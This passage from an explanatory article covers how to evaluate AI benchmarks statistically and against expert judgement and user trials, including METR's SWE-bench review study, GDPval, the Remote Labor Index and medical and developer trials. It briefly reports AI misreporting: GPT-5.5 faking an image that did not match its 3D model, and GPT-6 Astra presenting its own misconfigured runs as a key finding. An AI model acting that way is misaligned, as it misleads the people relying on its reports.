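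| Design | Tasks needed | Runs of a task per model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per task | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Paired, one run per task | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Paired, five runs per task | 600 | 3,000 |

Repeated runs therefore reduce the number of tasks needed but use more computing. They make sense when experts have to write each task by hand, or when nobody can add tasks to an existing benchmark. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

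Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a three-point gap. The example mistakenly puts the variance of the paired difference at 1/9. Its assumptions give 1/12, which would require only about 730 questions. Miller also estimates that running a 198-question benchmark, the size of GPQA Diamond, ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gap it can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the same correction, the figures are about 12.9 and 6.8. Either way, a benchmark of this size can't reliably separate models that are three points apart.

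Designers should also check the software they use to calculate how many tasks they need. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that widely used tools rely on a shortcut that gives half the required number when two models are close. In this example, the shortcut would give about 650 tasks instead of 1,300. Kotawala also examined 40 pairs of models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 11 were too close for the data to rank.

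Readers of a leaderboard also compare many pairs of models at once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all 20 were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would differ "significantly" by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A stricter threshold for each pair reduces these false alarms, but detecting real differences then requires still more tasks.

Many new agent benchmarks are far smaller than this because long tasks are expensive to build. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business software. The top three models got 43.9%, 43.8% and 43.2% of the available partial credit, so their order means almost nothing. On the stricter measure of whole tasks finished, Claude Opus 4.7 completed four (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%), so a difference of only two tasks doubles the success rate.

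### What the error bar leaves out

An ordinary error bar accounts for chance in which tasks the designer chose, but not for the evaluator's choice of prompt, LLM judge or temperature, because the evaluator usually tries only one of each. If a different prompt would have lowered the score by two points, the evaluator can't tell that from the results.

More tasks don't help, because the same prompt affects all of them. With N tasks and V prompts, the variance of the score is roughly

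(variance between tasks) / N + (variance between prompts) / V.

Suppose a model scores 80% on average, and switching between reasonable prompts moves its score by a typical two points. An evaluator who uses one prompt would get these results:

| Tasks | Reported 95% margin | Margin including the choice of prompt | How often the reported interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±3.9 points | ±5.5 points | 83% |
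| 10,000 | ±0.8 points | ±4.0 points | 30% |

The larger benchmark gives a better estimate, but its reported interval is far more misleading. The last column shows coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

Messing used three tests to measure coverage, which is how often the interval from a single setup contains the average over all setups. Each test had 45 setups that an evaluator might have chosen. Messing measured coverage first for ordinary intervals and then for intervals that allowed for the other sources of variation. The first test was the safety test in which judges' disagreements about particular items caused much of the variance. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. In the second test, judges rated the political leaning of 150 texts from 1 to 5. The third used 200 MMLU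 questions, which need no judge, so its setups covered three models and each interval was compared with the average for its own model.

| Test | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage of Messing's intervals |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning | 49% | 93% |

Ordinary intervals therefore worked for questions with a definite answer but failed when the grading involved judgement. These results probably make ordinary intervals look more reliable than they are, because all 45 setups used the same items. The intervals included an allowance for chance differences in which items were selected, but the items never changed, so the allowance could cover other errors instead. Messing's MMLU intervals were more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones but covered the target no more often. They also allow for the choice of model, which isn't a source of error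 when the question is how good one particular model is.

In a separate simulation, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing adjusted the variances to make the effect easy to see, so these percentages don't estimate its usual size.

The solution is to vary whichever factor contributes the most error. For the safety test, Messing estimates that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot can show roughly which source of variation is largest. One with 30 items, two prompts and three repeats takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. To measure how much scores vary between judges, the pilot has to include at least two of them.

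Averaging over judges can't correct a bias that they all share. For that, evaluators still need human grades.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

A single average also hides how consistent a model is. Two other measures describe what happens over k attempts at the same task:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

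If an evaluator has run a task m times and the agent succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. With six successes in ten runs and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

You can't work out from an agent's average score how often it will solve a task at least once in five attempts, or in all five. In the more feature-rich scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that same chance of being solved, at least one of five attempts would succeed 88% of the time, and all five would almost never succeed. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent could solve some tasks nearly every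 time and others hardly ever.

pass@k suits situations where a failed attempt costs little and something can pick out the successful one. The firm with the bug reports could generate five patches and keep one that passes its tests, as long as those tests are good. Without a reliable check, five attempts just leave the firm with five patches and no way to choose. pass@k also suits tests of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying.

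pass^k suits work that nobody checks, such as an agent that issues refunds to customers. An agent that handles a type of request correctly on 90% of attempts will handle ten such requests in a row correctly only about 35% of the time.

Both measures depend heavily on k, so one model's pass@5 score is not comparable with another model's single-attempt score. On SaaS-Bench, allowing three attempts instead of one raised partial-credit scores by about eight points, more than ten times the gap between the top three models.

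### Can a ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. Part of his answer is that models' rankings can stay much the same on new data even when their scores change. The classic example is ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019 by following the original procedure, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their order barely changed. Researchers who had picked the higher-scoring model had therefore usually picked the better one, even though the original scores overstated accuracy on new images.

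Revising a language model benchmark often changes scores much more than rankings, because errors shared by all the models largely cancel in a comparison. This happened when researchers filtered out easy questions, reworded leaked ones and repaired Terminal-Bench.

Errors cancel out of a comparison between models only if they affect the models equally. In Messing's MMLU data, the prompt's shared effect on all models accounted for 0.5% of the variance, while effects that differed between models accounted for 1.5%. Both are small, but most of the prompt's effect didn't cancel.

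Rankings of embedding models were much less stable in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), which altered the length, language and style of test texts. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.555 for English datasets, so about 22% of pairs swapped places. Repeating the same kind of alteration changed the order less, so randomness in the rewriting was not the main cause.

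Two benchmarks that seem to test the same skill can also rank models differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports this for GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of maths problems. One explanation is that some models had more practice on one type of question. To correct for this, Hardt and colleagues train every model on the same practice examples before testing it. The 2026 paper instead used a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training examples, and the two rankings then agreed much better. The method did not change rankings that already agreed, such as those on GSM8K and a variant of it.

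This supports Hardt's view, but it also changes what the ranking measures. A ranking after equal practice shows which model is the best starting point for a developer who plans to train it further. A firm that will use a model as sold needs a ranking made before that practice.

Models of very different ability are easy to rank, so a high correlation can hide changes among the top few. An evaluator can check for such changes by redrawing the tasks at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ranking each time. In the 500-task example, B would rank above A in about 96% of the redraws. If B led in only 60%, it would be fairer to call them tied. This check covers only the effect of chance in which tasks were selected, so the evaluator should also repeat the ranking with other prompts and judges.

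### What to report beside a score

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions. This is a good starting point, because an error bar means little unless readers know which kind of accuracy it describes. NIST also proposes statistical models that estimate both from the results of several AI models. Messing counts only two sources of variation in that approach, so evaluators who use it still need separate tests for the effects of prompts and judges.

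Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and clusters, the standard error, and the paired difference between models. Messing's minimum list adds the exact prompts, the model version, provider and date, the temperature, the number of repeats and the scoring rules. Bjarnason and colleagues would also include pass@k and pass^k for agents. For the comparison between models A and B, a report might look like this:

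| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success on new bug reports of the same kind |
| Tasks and runs | 500 independently drawn tasks, one run each |
| Scores, with standard errors | A: 80.0% (1.8), B: 83.0% (1.7) |
| Paired difference | B leads by 3.0 points (95% interval −0.4 to 6.4) |
| Tasks that only one model passed | A: 30, B: 45 |
| Prompt, scaffold and grader | One of each, with full text and version numbers |
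| Variation not measured | Other prompts and scaffolds, repeated runs |
| Selection | No other runs made, and the comparison planned in advance |
| Conclusion | B may be better, but the data don't settle it |

No formula can correct for selective reporting when the unpublished results are unavailable. Messing cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. An error bar calculated from that version's votes would have looked normal.

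## Comparing benchmark grades with expert judgement of the same work

A statistically solid lead on a benchmark matters little if nobody would use the work that passed. To find out whether people would use it, an evaluator needs a criterion, which is an outcome outside the benchmark to check its scores against. One fairly direct criterion is the judgement of people who accept or reject such work professionally. They can judge the same outputs that the benchmark graded, so any disagreement comes from the grading and not from different tasks or a luckier run.

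### How to run the comparison

For the firm with the bug reports, the judges would be the engineers who normally approve changes to its code. The firm could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the agent's patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and another of those that failed.
2. Add human patches for the same bugs, in the same format.
3. Remove anything that shows who or what wrote each patch, and shuffle them.
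4. Ask the engineers to accept or reject each patch as they would at work, and to record the main reason for every rejection.
5. Have two engineers judge some of the patches separately, to see how often they agree.
6. Weight the results by the shares of all attempts that passed and failed.

Suppose the agent passes the tests on 600 of 1,000 attempts. The engineers accept 50 of the 100 passing patches they review and 5 of the 100 failing ones. The estimated acceptance rate is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 32%. If they had reviewed only passing patches, they could not have estimated how many acceptable patches fail the tests.

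The reasons for a rejection matter because a rejection doesn't always mean the tests were wrong. If the patch leaves the bug in place, the tests gave a false pass. But the firm may also reject a patch that fixes the bug, as the tests correctly showed, because nobody else can follow the code.

### METR's study of SWE-bench Verified

METR published a comparison of this kind in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and these three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them which patches were written by humans and which by models.

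The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, with two differences. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 57% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 22% of attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

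The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer. Maintainers saw several patches for the same bug, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

Some rejected patches didn't fix the bug, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many were rejected only for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or style that broke the project's rules. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly by writing better code. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5's 63, but its code quality was substantially worse.

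The gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates is well established for these models, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the score.

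METR concludes that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified shouldn't be read as the share of real bugs an agent can resolve. It does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, or that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, since better prompts might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is well behind today's best, so the 24-point difference is not an estimate for current agents.

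### Adjusting for the human baseline

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches pass the tests and maintainers accept half of those. The raw acceptance rate is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%. Dividing by the human baseline of 68% gives 0.30 / 0.68, or 44%, so the gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate shrinks from 30 points to 16.

This is the formula for correcting an LLM judge's errors, with sensitivity set to 68% and specificity to 100%. It assumes that maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches, whoever wrote them, and accept no bad ones. If they accepted 10% of the bad patches that passed the tests, the share of passing patches that were truly acceptable would be (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 69%. The adjusted rate would be 0.60 × 0.69, or 41%.

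The adjustment is fair if maintainers reject human and AI patches for the same incidental reasons, such as a style rule that has since changed or an unusually strict reviewer. Such reasons plausibly explain many of the rejections of human patches. The maintainers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they were often objecting to small things.

Other differences could bias the adjusted AI rate. A maintainer might recognise a human patch that is already in the project, which would raise the baseline and make the adjusted rate too low. The human patches had also been through review before the projects accepted them, whereas the agents submitted first drafts. Human first drafts would probably have set a lower baseline. Dividing by 68% also doesn't correct for a maintainer being tougher on a patch because it looks AI-written.

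The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 38% and 56%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even with a baseline of 54%, the average gap in its study would still be about 15 points.

Whether to adjust the figure depends on its use. A firm that wants to know how many of the agent's patches its engineers will send back needs the raw 30%, because those engineers will be just as inconsistent after the firm adopts the agent. The adjusted figure is better for comparing an agent's work with accepted human work under the same review.

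### Did the tests also reject good patches?

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

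The 3.7% is probably too low for the benchmark as a whole, because correct patches that fail are likely to be concentrated in the faulty tasks. OpenAI had found 82 of this benchmark's 500 tasks seriously faulty, and it later judged roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken. Both shares are well above 3.7%, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because OpenAI counted faulty tasks, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be a bad patch.

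False fails could make the gap noticeably smaller, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it. About 43% of attempts in METR's study failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of those, the raw acceptance rate would rise by about four points and the adjusted rate by six, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 18. To close the gap completely, maintainers would have to accept about 38% of the failing patches. That is almost the same as the 39% of passing patches they did accept, so the tests would have to be nearly worthless as a guide to quality.

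### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks of professional work base their scores on expert judgement. One is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare unlabelled work from a model and a human expert and say which is better. In the first round of tests, each comparison took over an hour.

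*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's work with that of professionals on 240 completed projects, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought most of them from freelancers, along with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's.

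| | METR's study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Past bugs in open-source projects | Professionals' own work, rewritten as tasks | Completed projects, mostly freelance |
| Judges | Maintainers of those projects | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Main question | Would you accept this patch? | Which piece of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
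| Do judges know which work is human? | Not told | Not told | Yes |
| Agreement between judges | Not measured | 71% | 94.4% |
| Role of human work | Judged in the same way, 68% accepted | Opponent in each comparison | Reference, assumed acceptable |

The agreement figures are misleading if read side by side. GDPval's measure gives full marks when two experts choose the same winner, half marks when only one of them calls a tie, and none when they choose opposite winners. Two experts who picked winners by tossing a coin would score 50%, so 71% is only moderate agreement. Some outputs also revealed their source even with the labels hidden, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

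Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every AI submission was a failure when Mazeika and colleagues measured this. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is little evidence of whether evaluators could agree on a borderline case. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets better, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them longer than the 11 minutes that evaluations took on average.

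The index also has no human baseline like METR's. Evaluators never judge a second freelancer's version of the same project, so we don't know how often they would accept one. If they judge as METR's maintainers did, that rate could be well below 100%, and an automation rate of, say, 60% might be close to what another human would get.

### Why the latest results are so far apart

At GDPval's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on GDPval-AA v2, its own adaptation of the tasks, and rated the model about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 44% of direct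 comparisons. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index at launch was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These are about 38, 20 and 15 projects out of 240, so Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. Some of the rise since launch comes from a better setup, which gives models over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the default $50 because its tokens cost more.

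GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the index, even though both compare its output with a professional's. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. GDPval covers self-contained desk work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, with full instructions. The index has many projects in 3D design, video and architecture, where an agent has to operate specialist software and check the result by eye. Of the submissions from models tested at the index's launch, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. The judging may also contribute, since the index's evaluators know which version is the AI's. No study has had the same judges apply both standards to the same work, so the effect of each factor is unknown.

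Work that loses to a human's on GDPval is often still usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as unfit for use, including 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of ratings, they thought GPT-5's version was better. A win guarantees only that the human version wasn't better, so both versions could be unacceptable.

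Replacing the human judges would make these tests far cheaper, but it has not worked well so far. GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agree with each other, but it does worse on strong OpenAI models and is itself based on an OpenAI model. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned its threshold to match the human acceptance rate of 3.3% on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. The LLM judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress between human evaluations.

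### What a single verdict leaves out

In all of these studies, the judges give one verdict on a finished piece of work, whereas in ordinary work they would usually send comments back. OpenAI points out that the code changes behind SWE-bench Pro often came out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR's agents had no such exchange, and some of their rejected patches may have needed only a few minutes' work. When METR counted every patch that maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, the unadjusted gap fell by about a third, from 34.9 points to 23.8.

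A benchmark could measure this by passing the reviewer's comments to the agent and letting it try again. Suppose maintainers accept 30% of patches at first and half of the rest after one revision. The acceptance rate rises to 65%, but each patch needs an average of 1.7 reviews. The benchmark should report both numbers, because an agent that needs many reviews to get its work accepted may not save anyone time. The newer Remote Labor Index results include revisions, but the comments come from a second AI agent that plays a demanding client. Its comments can point out a missing file but not what the real client had in mind.

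Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time review takes up. If an expert lets the model try once, checks the result and redoes the task when the model's version isn't good enough, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time,

where w is the model's win rate. On GDPval's public tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took under five minutes and won 39% of the time, which gives a total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way would make the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would finish later than by working alone.

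The estimate is pessimistic in assuming that the expert starts from scratch even when the model's version needs only small corrections, but optimistic in leaving out the damage from a catastrophic mistake. It also depends on GDPval's detailed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An expert who has to write such detailed instructions first would save less time.

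For this reason, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that models making progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index will also be more useful in practice, but they don't think high scores would mean AI could take over whole jobs. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, where the model has to gather much of the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the items on the checklists for judging employees' work, but that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

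The missing items can matter more than the percentage suggests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report might earn most of the marks on a checklist but would mislead a colleague who trusted it.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why none of the work was acceptable. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A firm estimating how much of its work AI can do would need to include such tasks. Newer models have not changed the result on the remaining tasks. None of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard for employees.

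## Testing whether scores predict results with real users

Work that experts would accept in a test may still not help the person who asked for it much. A benchmark gives the model a complete task, but in ordinary use a person decides what to tell the model, reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or overlook the right diagnosis when the model lists three. A programmer may spend longer checking a patch than it would have taken to write one, and maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests. People also bring different tasks once they have the tool, including some they would never have started without it. Researchers have to observe people using the models to find out how much these differences matter.

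### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

An Oxford-led team tested this for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

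The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version of the test in which another language model played the patient.

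| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Just under half | No significant difference from people using the models |

Having a chatbot made people worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and its figure for conditions is calculated from that ratio.

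In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the person never gave the rest. People also failed to use much of what the models offered. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, as were 39% of those on people's final lists, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

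The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Neither benchmark questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for a user study, would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Scores on the questions were largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard. The simulated patients' results came closer to real people's for choosing a course of action, but were unrelated to them for naming conditions. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations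 of model and scenario, either all of them chose the right course of action or none did.

Participants earned £2.25 and had no symptoms, so they may have been less careful than someone who was ill. But the control group had the same incentives, so the comparison between groups is still fair. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. All three are far behind today's best, so the trial doesn't show how people would do with a current one. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information. More medical knowledge would probably help less, since the models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

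### METR's trials with software developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

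The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The developers listed their tasks before the random assignment, which makes the result easier to interpret than a count of code written, because AI can increase the amount of code or split one change into three without anyone getting more done.

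Checking the AI's output seems to have contributed to the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They also knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive, because the trial was too small to test each one. They also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

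METR started a second trial in August 2025, as developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. This one had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

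In February 2026, METR said these newer figures were unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, so they found it hard to report how long either had taken.

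Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and saves 5% on the other 60. The true saving is 23%, but a trial will find only 16% if the developer holds back half of the tasks that AI is good at. A reanalysis of METR's data gives some support for a bias in this direction. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all the submitted tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The speedup could have been larger on the tasks that developers never submitted.

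METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Some of the change could also be chance. Another reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that effects vary between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeats of the first trial could have found developers taking anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, even with the same AI.

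A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on this task, but the pilot tested no other tasks and didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

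### Predicting the result before measuring it

A firm that wants to know whether a benchmark is a good guide to its own results should write down a prediction before it sees them. Otherwise it can easily decide afterward that the score predicted whatever happened.

The firm with the bug reports starts with its decision, which is whether to buy an agent for all its engineers. It chooses to base that decision on engineers' time per resolved bug, including time spent writing instructions, checking work and redoing it. Given the agent's price, the firm will buy it if the agent cuts that time by at least 15%.

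A bug now takes an engineer 240 minutes, and the firm assumes that instructing the agent and checking its patch will take 30. As in the GDPval time estimate, the engineer redoes the work if the patch isn't good enough, so the expected time is

30 + (1 − share of patches accepted) × 240.

The agent passes the tests on 60% of the firm's past bugs. If the firm assumed that engineers would accept all of those patches and no others, it would predict 126 minutes, a saving of 48%. Its engineers have already reviewed a sample and accepted the equivalent of 32% of all attempts, which gives a prediction of 193 minutes, a saving of about 20%. The firm records both predictions, then runs a trial in which it randomly picks which incoming bugs go to the agent first.

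Suppose bugs in the agent group took an average of 211 minutes to fix, a saving of 12%. The engineers accepted 32% of the patches, as predicted, but spent 48 minutes checking each one instead of the predicted 30. The benchmark score alone was a very poor predictor. The engineers' review predicted acceptance well, and the remaining error came from the checking time. The firm could now try the agent only on small fixes, which are quicker to check and more likely to work.

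The firm should also check the margin of error before rejecting the agent, because the difference between 12% and 15% may be due to chance. METR's first trial had a margin of about 18 points with 246 tasks. If the firm's bugs varied as much, it would need over 3,000 of them to get the margin down to five points.

The firm should count every bug assigned to the agent, including those where the engineer didn't use it. METR's developers used no AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to. If the firm leaves such bugs out, it is comparing bugs that engineers chose to give to the agent with all the bugs in the other group, and random assignment no longer protects against bias. If engineers share tips or review each other's code, it is better to assign whole teams to work with or without the agent.

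A staged release is a practical alternative when the firm has already decided to try the agent widely. The firm gives teams access in random order, and teams still waiting serve as the control group. Management can also stop the release if the first teams run into trouble.

The result applies to one agent and one group of engineers. New staff who don't know the code might benefit more than veterans, and a new model's output may need less checking. Repeating a full trial for each model would be expensive, but a smaller one could show whether the old prediction still holds. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes paying engineers to do the same set of about 50 tasks with each new model. The author estimates this would cost around $10,000 per model, at an hour per task. The method relies on estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI, so it is better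 for comparing models than for measuring the total benefit.

### Trials, A/B tests, usage records and ratings

Companies often have cheaper evidence than a trial:

| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
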